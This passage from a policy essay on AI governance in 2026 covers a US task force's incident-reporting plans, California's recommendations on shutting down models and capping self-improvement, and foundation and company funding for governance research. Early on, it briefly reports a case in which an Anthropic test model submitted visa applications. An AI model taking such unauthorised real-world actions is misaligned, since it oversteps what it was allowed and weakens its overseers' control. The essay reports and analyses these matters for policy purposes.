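One of those questions, which the charter proposes examining, is whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get round a model's safeguards, according to Hindustan Times. Michael is to build the reporting system. According to Stan, the group's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, and its leaders used it to warn all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

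A reporting system is a good subject for a task force because it gives officials something concrete to test and amend. They could give several companies the same invented incidents and see whether the companies report the same ones. But the designers also have to decide who receives the reports. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to send confidential accounts of near misses to NASA, which has no power over their licences. The Federal Aviation Administration, which does have that power, pays for the system and generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly, so that it learns about many more mistakes.

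The Force has so far moved toward enforcement. One of its vice chairs runs the FTC, which can sue companies. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and serve as the department's main contact with the Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Company lawyers who see this will advise caution about reporting anything the government might not otherwise discover. Serious incidents that harm outsiders call for a legal duty to report and penalties. But an office that cannot prosecute would probably learn more about near misses inside a laboratory.

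The Justice Department's task force is the most visible new organisation to come from the administration's policy, but the Force's research had little influence on it. The memorandum creating it is dated 13 October, two days before the Force adopted its charter. The department's task force must also advise on legislation that encourages AI "without burdensome regulation", so part of its position on regulation was decided in advance.

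### Supporters and critics

Supporters mostly argue that a coordinating group is better than what came before. A Mint column, *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*, calls the Force's remit "a fine starting place" for a government that had done little to oversee the industry. This is fair, because breaches of AI systems can involve intelligence agencies, prosecutors, the Pentagon and several regulators, and somebody has to decide which of them acts first.

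Kupor has gone further than the Accord in describing what he wants. In a 12 October interview reported by MeriTalk, he said the government was not "just going to sit around" and wait for companies to say they had done their work. He suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the power to verify the results and enforce the law. He opposed a general slowdown because it would not stop other countries. Clayton expects the arrangements to develop through dialogue and has pointed to how the SEC and the Federal Reserve manage risk. Both examples support stronger powers than the Accord provides, since Federal Reserve examiners have a legal right to inspect a bank's records and can order the bank to change its behaviour.

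Democrats in Congress doubted that a task force could replace enforceable safeguards. Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would protect anyone or was a public relations exercise, which will become clear in February. Representative Lori Trahan made the more serious objection, that it had no durable strategy authorised by Congress. The President can end the Force at any time, so a company that dislikes its recommendations can wait for the next president or for Wiles to let the group's term expire.

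### California's expert groups

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, set a narrower task in September 2026, when he ordered a group of experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws and to study how companies and the state could shut down a dangerous model. The group included the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Alondra Nelson, who had proposed the genome project's ethics programme as a model for AI. Newsom presented their recommendations on 18 November, according to an admiring account in Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

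The group proposed that the state, rather than companies, set baseline standards, and that independent testers check models during training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their own models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. These proposals are open to dispute, and the cap would be especially hard to define, but they are specific enough for legislators to draft into a bill and vote on.

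An earlier California group shows that this can work. In September 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill on frontier AI, and asked a group of experts for a better approach. They reported in June 2025 and recommended that the state require companies to be open about their safety practices, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents. The following month Wiener added such requirements to SB 53, a bill he had already introduced, and Newsom signed it that September. Wiener would certainly have tried again without the group, but the timing of his amendments is good evidence that it affected the bill's content. Newsom would also have found it awkward to veto a bill based on advice he had commissioned.

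California can regulate companies within its jurisdiction but cannot negotiate with China, and the Trump administration has tried since December 2025 to restrict state AI rules. The new recommendations still need legislation. They have a better chance of being adopted than most such recommendations, because California asked for changes to particular laws and its legislature passes AI bills nearly every year.

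### The Congress that will receive the report

When the Super Intelligence Force reports in February 2027, Democrats will control both houses of Congress. After the November elections they held at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats plan to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents but have not agreed which committees will do it. House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which intends to assess the causes of incidents and help write bills.

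Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, the incident-reporting bill of July 2026. Politico reported that her new version would expand incident reporting, require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, and override only state laws that are less strict. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes.

If Trump vetoed such a bill and every member voted, Democrats would need at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. Congress could learn from the Force's report which requirements the President would accept. Trahan's bill already contains a legal duty to report incidents. If Clayton recommends one too, the two sides would mainly have to negotiate over who receives the reports and how far the duty extends.

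## AI governance programmes paid for by foundations and AI companies

Private donors can pay for design work that governments have not commissioned, without waiting for a legislature. Ten American foundations have promised $500 million over five years to an initiative called Humanity AI, about eight times the annual budget of Wallsten's proposed institute. Anthropic has set up an internal research institute, and the foundation that controls OpenAI has pledged $25 billion for health and "AI resilience". Very little of this money seems to go to designing institutions.

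### Humanity AI's first grants

Ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mellon, launched Humanity AI in October 2025. The MacArthur Foundation lists its five areas as democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. The areas are broad; security, for example, covers driverless cars and automated loan decisions. The foundations make "aligned" grants from their own budgets and also have a pooled fund, which the charity Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages.

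Humanity AI, a pooled fund, announced its first awards, totalling more than $18 million, on 12 May 2026 (Mellon Foundation, *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, 2026). Of this, $10 million was reserved for a later open call and $8 million already had recipients. The Ford Foundation's version of the announcement lists ten organisations that received $500,000 each, including the AI Now Institute, which works on holding AI companies accountable; the Council on Foreign Relations; the Pulitzer Center, which supports journalists; and Kinfolk Tech, which uses art and technology to change how people remember the past. The remaining $3 million pays for AI Civics, a programme on how communities can influence AI, which will begin in public libraries.

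At the $300,000 per person per year assumed earlier for a design programme, $500,000 would employ one person for twenty months. MacArthur Foundation's *10 million to advance AI by and for people* describes an earlier, somewhat larger set of aligned grants, in which eight organisations received between $500,000 and $2 million each. Three organisations received grants in both rounds. Across the two rounds, 17 organisations received an average of about $1 million each. None of the published descriptions commits a recipient to drafting a law, a charter or an inspection procedure.

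Humanity AI had no permanent head when it chose the May grants. Omidyar Network announced Beth Goldberg as Humanity AI's first executive director on 29 July, nine months after the launch (*Beth Goldberg, Leader in Public Interest Technology and Civil Society*, 2026). Goldberg came from Jigsaw, a Google unit that develops technology for public benefit.

Humanity AI's open call followed on 10 September, with a deadline of 21 October. *Open Call for Proposals* (Humanity AI, 2026) offers grants of $75,000 to $1 million for up to three years, so the $10 million could pay for between ten and 133 projects. The call covers education, labour and culture, but not democracy or security, and excludes projects that are mainly research. A team designing an agency to inspect data centres would therefore almost certainly be ineligible, though workers who want to negotiate enforceable standards for AI in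 their workplace could apply. The pooled fund appears to have awarded only the $8 million from May so far.

### Many small grants or one large team

The foundations spread their money deliberately. Siegel Endowment's president, Katy Knight, calls AI's future "a democratic challenge" in the endowment's *Who Controls AI?* and says it needs the voices of the people it affects. This is a good argument for much of what Humanity AI wants to do. Teachers and film editors face different problems with AI, and their own organisations probably understand those problems better than a central institute would. School boards and employers can also adopt local rules without waiting for a treaty.

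Spreading the money also lets a funder support groups that are unlikely to agree on what a good AI policy is, such as the Council on Foreign Relations and the AI Now Institute, without deciding which is right. It helps, too, because nobody knows which questions will matter in ten years. The genome project's ethics research on gene patents, for example, became important only years later.

But making many grants hedges against failure only if they fund separate attempts at the same task. Any one of the Vaccine Taskforce's seven vaccines might have solved most of the problem alone, whereas a grant of $500,000 to train journalists and another to advise colleges fund different tasks. No number of grants of this kind will design a verification body, because that requires lawyers, engineers and former inspectors to work together for several years.

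Humanity AI could afford both approaches. A tenth of its $500 million would employ 33 people for five years on one institution, leaving $450 million for everyone else. The foundations would have to choose the institution and accept that some of their grant recipients would oppose it. They could lose the whole $50 million if they chose the wrong question or the wrong leader, but this is probably worth the risk for work that cannot be done with small grants.

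### Six designs for $90,000

In 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit best known for its 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, funded institutional design directly. In its *Call for proposed designs for global institutions governing AI*, the institute asked how a global body could keep the world stable whether there were no AGI projects, one or several. Applicants could consider who should run a single global project, how to catch countries that cheat, and whether Vanuatu should have the same voting weight as Japan. The institute argued that without a clear account of how trustworthy global governance could work, people would assume it was impossible.

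Future of Life Institute (2024) announced six design grants of $15,000 each, along with ten on AI and development. The two competitions together had attracted 130 entrants from 39 countries. The six designs were:

- a global agency to manage AGI projects;
- a "Fair Trade AI" scheme to ensure that AGI is ethical and trustworthy;
- an international AI agency combined with a "CERN for AI";
- a treaty prohibiting misaligned AGI;
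- an international organisation to regulate and monitor AGI development;
- a network of publicly funded laboratories.

The total was $90,000, less than a fifth of what Kinfolk Tech received from Humanity AI. At the assumed rate, it would pay one person for less than four months. The papers were due on 13 September, about nine weeks after the public announcement. The five consultants in 1946 had slightly less time, but they were working for a government that had asked for a plan.

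The institute judged applications on the researcher's record, originality, contribution to knowledge and treatment of AGI risks. It had no separate criterion for whether any government would adopt the design. Such grants are a cheap way to collect ideas, and a funder could sensibly have followed them with a few million dollars to develop the best two. Other money is spent on designing AI institutions, but this competition offered strikingly little given how powerful the technology is.

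### The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford

A large grant does not guarantee that a research group will last. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects, including the dangers of advanced AI. Private donors paid for much of its work. In 2018 the American funder Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of up to about £13.4 million over three years, a large sum for a few dozen researchers.

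The institute belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. By the institute's account, the faculty stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020, then decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. In its final report, the researcher Anders Sandberg wrote that bureaucracy had slowly suffocated it. An administrator had counted 308 emails before the institute could use a small grant that the funder and the university had already approved. Sandberg also partly blamed the institute, which he said had put too little effort into university politics and had sometimes misjudged how its messages would sound to colleagues elsewhere in Oxford.

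The university gave no specific reason for closing the institute, but said the decision followed one of its regular reviews of how best to organise its research. It praised the institute's contribution to a new field and expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work.

The two accounts hardly contradict each other, because neither gives poor research or a lack of money as the cause. The faculty may have had reasonable concerns, since it was responsible for the institute's employment contracts and much of the work was far from ordinary philosophy. But the donors had no protection against this kind of failure, because guaranteeing salaries for ten years is no use if the host forbids hiring.

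The Centre for the Governance of AI, which helped to write the British template for safety cases, began as part of the institute and survived by becoming an independent nonprofit in 2021. This is a good argument for Wallsten's plan to make his own institute independent from the start. A university gives a new centre prestige and access to students, but a centre that hires quickly and works across disciplines should negotiate control over its own appointments before joining one.

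### The Anthropic Institute

Anthropic launched an institute in March 2026 to study how AI affects society and to inform policy, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic forms institute to study long-term AI risks facing society* (2026). Co-founder Jack Clark heads it. It began with around 30 people from three existing teams, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. The Frontier Red Team tests the limits of what models can do, Societal Impacts studies how people use them, and Economic Research studies their effects on jobs and the economy. New staff included Matt Botvinick, who would lead work on AI and the rule of law.

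In May Anthropic (2026) published a research agenda with 35 topics in four areas:

- **Economic diffusion:** who adopts AI, what happens to jobs, and how societies could share the gains.
- **Threats and resilience:** whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how to prepare for a crisis.
- **AI systems in the wild:** how AI changes people's beliefs and habits, and which laws could apply to AI agents that act without supervision.
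- **AI-driven R&D:** how to measure and control research in which AI systems help to build their successors.

Several of the topics are close to institutional design. One is what companies and governments would need in an AI crisis as an equivalent of the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Another is who should have the power to slow down AI research that has begun to accelerate itself. But 35 topics is a lot for about 30 people, and the agenda is almost as broad as that of the IBM-funded Harvard programme.

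Unlike the Harvard programme, the institute is part of a company that might use its research. Anthropic says that the research will shape its decisions, and it expects the work to inform its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to choose the company's directors. The agenda also includes a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, meaning a rapid acceleration of AI progress driven by AI itself. The institute could start by giving Anthropic's executives invented reports that a model was improving its successor much faster than planned. It could record who had the authority to stop the work, how long the decision took and when the board found out, then change the procedure and repeat the exercise. Outside researchers could not make executives take part in such a drill.

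### What the institute publishes, and who controls the data

The institute's teams have published a lot, though mostly on how people use AI and how it affects the economy. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* lists a March study in which nearly 81,000 users described their hopes and fears about AI. It appeared a week after the launch, so most of the work must have been done earlier. Anthropic's *Economics* includes scenarios for the economy's future. The company has also published a review of evidence on worker retraining by one of its researchers and the independent researcher David Roodman. By 1 December 2026, Anthropic's *Research* listed 97 posts from the three teams, including some from before the institute existed.

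Access to AI companies' data is valuable for this research. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains that outsiders can use public datasets, which contain too much casual use, or rely on the companies' analyses, which often address the companies' own questions. Anthropic therefore let three outside groups design studies of how people use its Claude models. Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analysed it.

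This is a sensible arrangement, and other companies should copy it. It gives Anthropic less control over the questions, but the company still controls access. Aggregate data on customers also can't show whether managers ignored a safety warning or released a model too early.

The institute's staff have the access but lack the independence, because they work for the company they study, whereas the scholars IBM funded worked for Harvard. Anthropic promises that the institute will report "candidly", but its launch statement does not give researchers a right to publish without the company's approval. The pressure on them may grow because Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and an embarrassing finding could cost the company and its employees a lot of money. Clark has said he has "no concerns" about funding for the research, but researchers with a secure budget may still be reluctant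 to displease their employer.

Anthropic also funds outside research on a small scale. Its economics programme has offered researchers $10,000 to $50,000 for studies they can finish in six months. In October 2026 Anthropic promised 5 per cent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, as *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* (2026) reports. The fund could pay for far more outside research, but Anthropic will own it completely. An endowment of the kind Wallsten proposes would protect researchers much better.

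Governments should consider the institute's evidence, particularly on jobs and on how fast AI research is moving, because outsiders cannot collect much of it. But they should not let the institute judge whether Anthropic's own safety policies work. Someone who can read the company's records and does not depend on the company for a salary should do that.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Neither of Anthropic's main American rivals seems to have a comparable institute. Google's DeepMind set up a research unit called Ethics & Society in 2017 and planned to expand it to about 25 people within a year, but it did not last as a separate institute. Google DeepMind still employs governance researchers, and Allan Dafoe, who studied the Baruch Plan with Zaidi, later joined the company.

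OpenAI has a much richer foundation. The nonprofit controls the company and in March 2026 owned 26 per cent of it, a stake worth about $130 billion, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The foundation gave away just $7.6 million in 2024. It announced the $25 billion pledge in October 2025 without a time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), and in March 2026 it promised to spend at least $1 billion within a year.

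Governance is a small part of these plans. The AI resilience programme covers model safety, the protection of young users and preparation for biological threats, and the OpenAI Foundation describes its purpose as supporting "practical technical solutions". The foundation has also spread money even more widely than Humanity AI. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 nonprofits that will share $50 million, an average of about $307,000 each, to explore how AI could help in areas such as community services and local journalism.

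The foundation has its own conflict of interest, because a strict new regulator could reduce the value of the shares that fund its grants. But it is unusually powerful for a funder because its board governs OpenAI. It could pay for the design of a procedure for stopping a dangerous training run, then require the company to adopt it. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor who studies nonprofits, told WTOP News that whether OpenAI's product serves humanity matters as much as how the nonprofit spends its money.

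OpenAI itself has paid for some institutional design through small grants. Its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced 14 outside projects in August, chosen from more than 400 applicants. They share $1 million, an average of about $71,000 each, plus up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models. The Progressive Policy Institute will design "livelihood insurance", which would pay people when their whole occupation changes, and identify the laws it would require. The Nuclear Threat Initiative will examine whether countries can legally share information about AI and biological risks, then design a basic system for doing so.

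Another grant went to the Institute for Security and Technology, which will work out how to recognise AI systems that are improving themselves without control. It will classify such incidents and specify when a company should alert other companies or the government. The Super Intelligence Force could use this work in the reporting system that Emil Michael is supposed to build. But the projects last six months, so they will finish around mid-February 2027, when the Force's report is due. The researchers would need to show Michael their drafts well before then.
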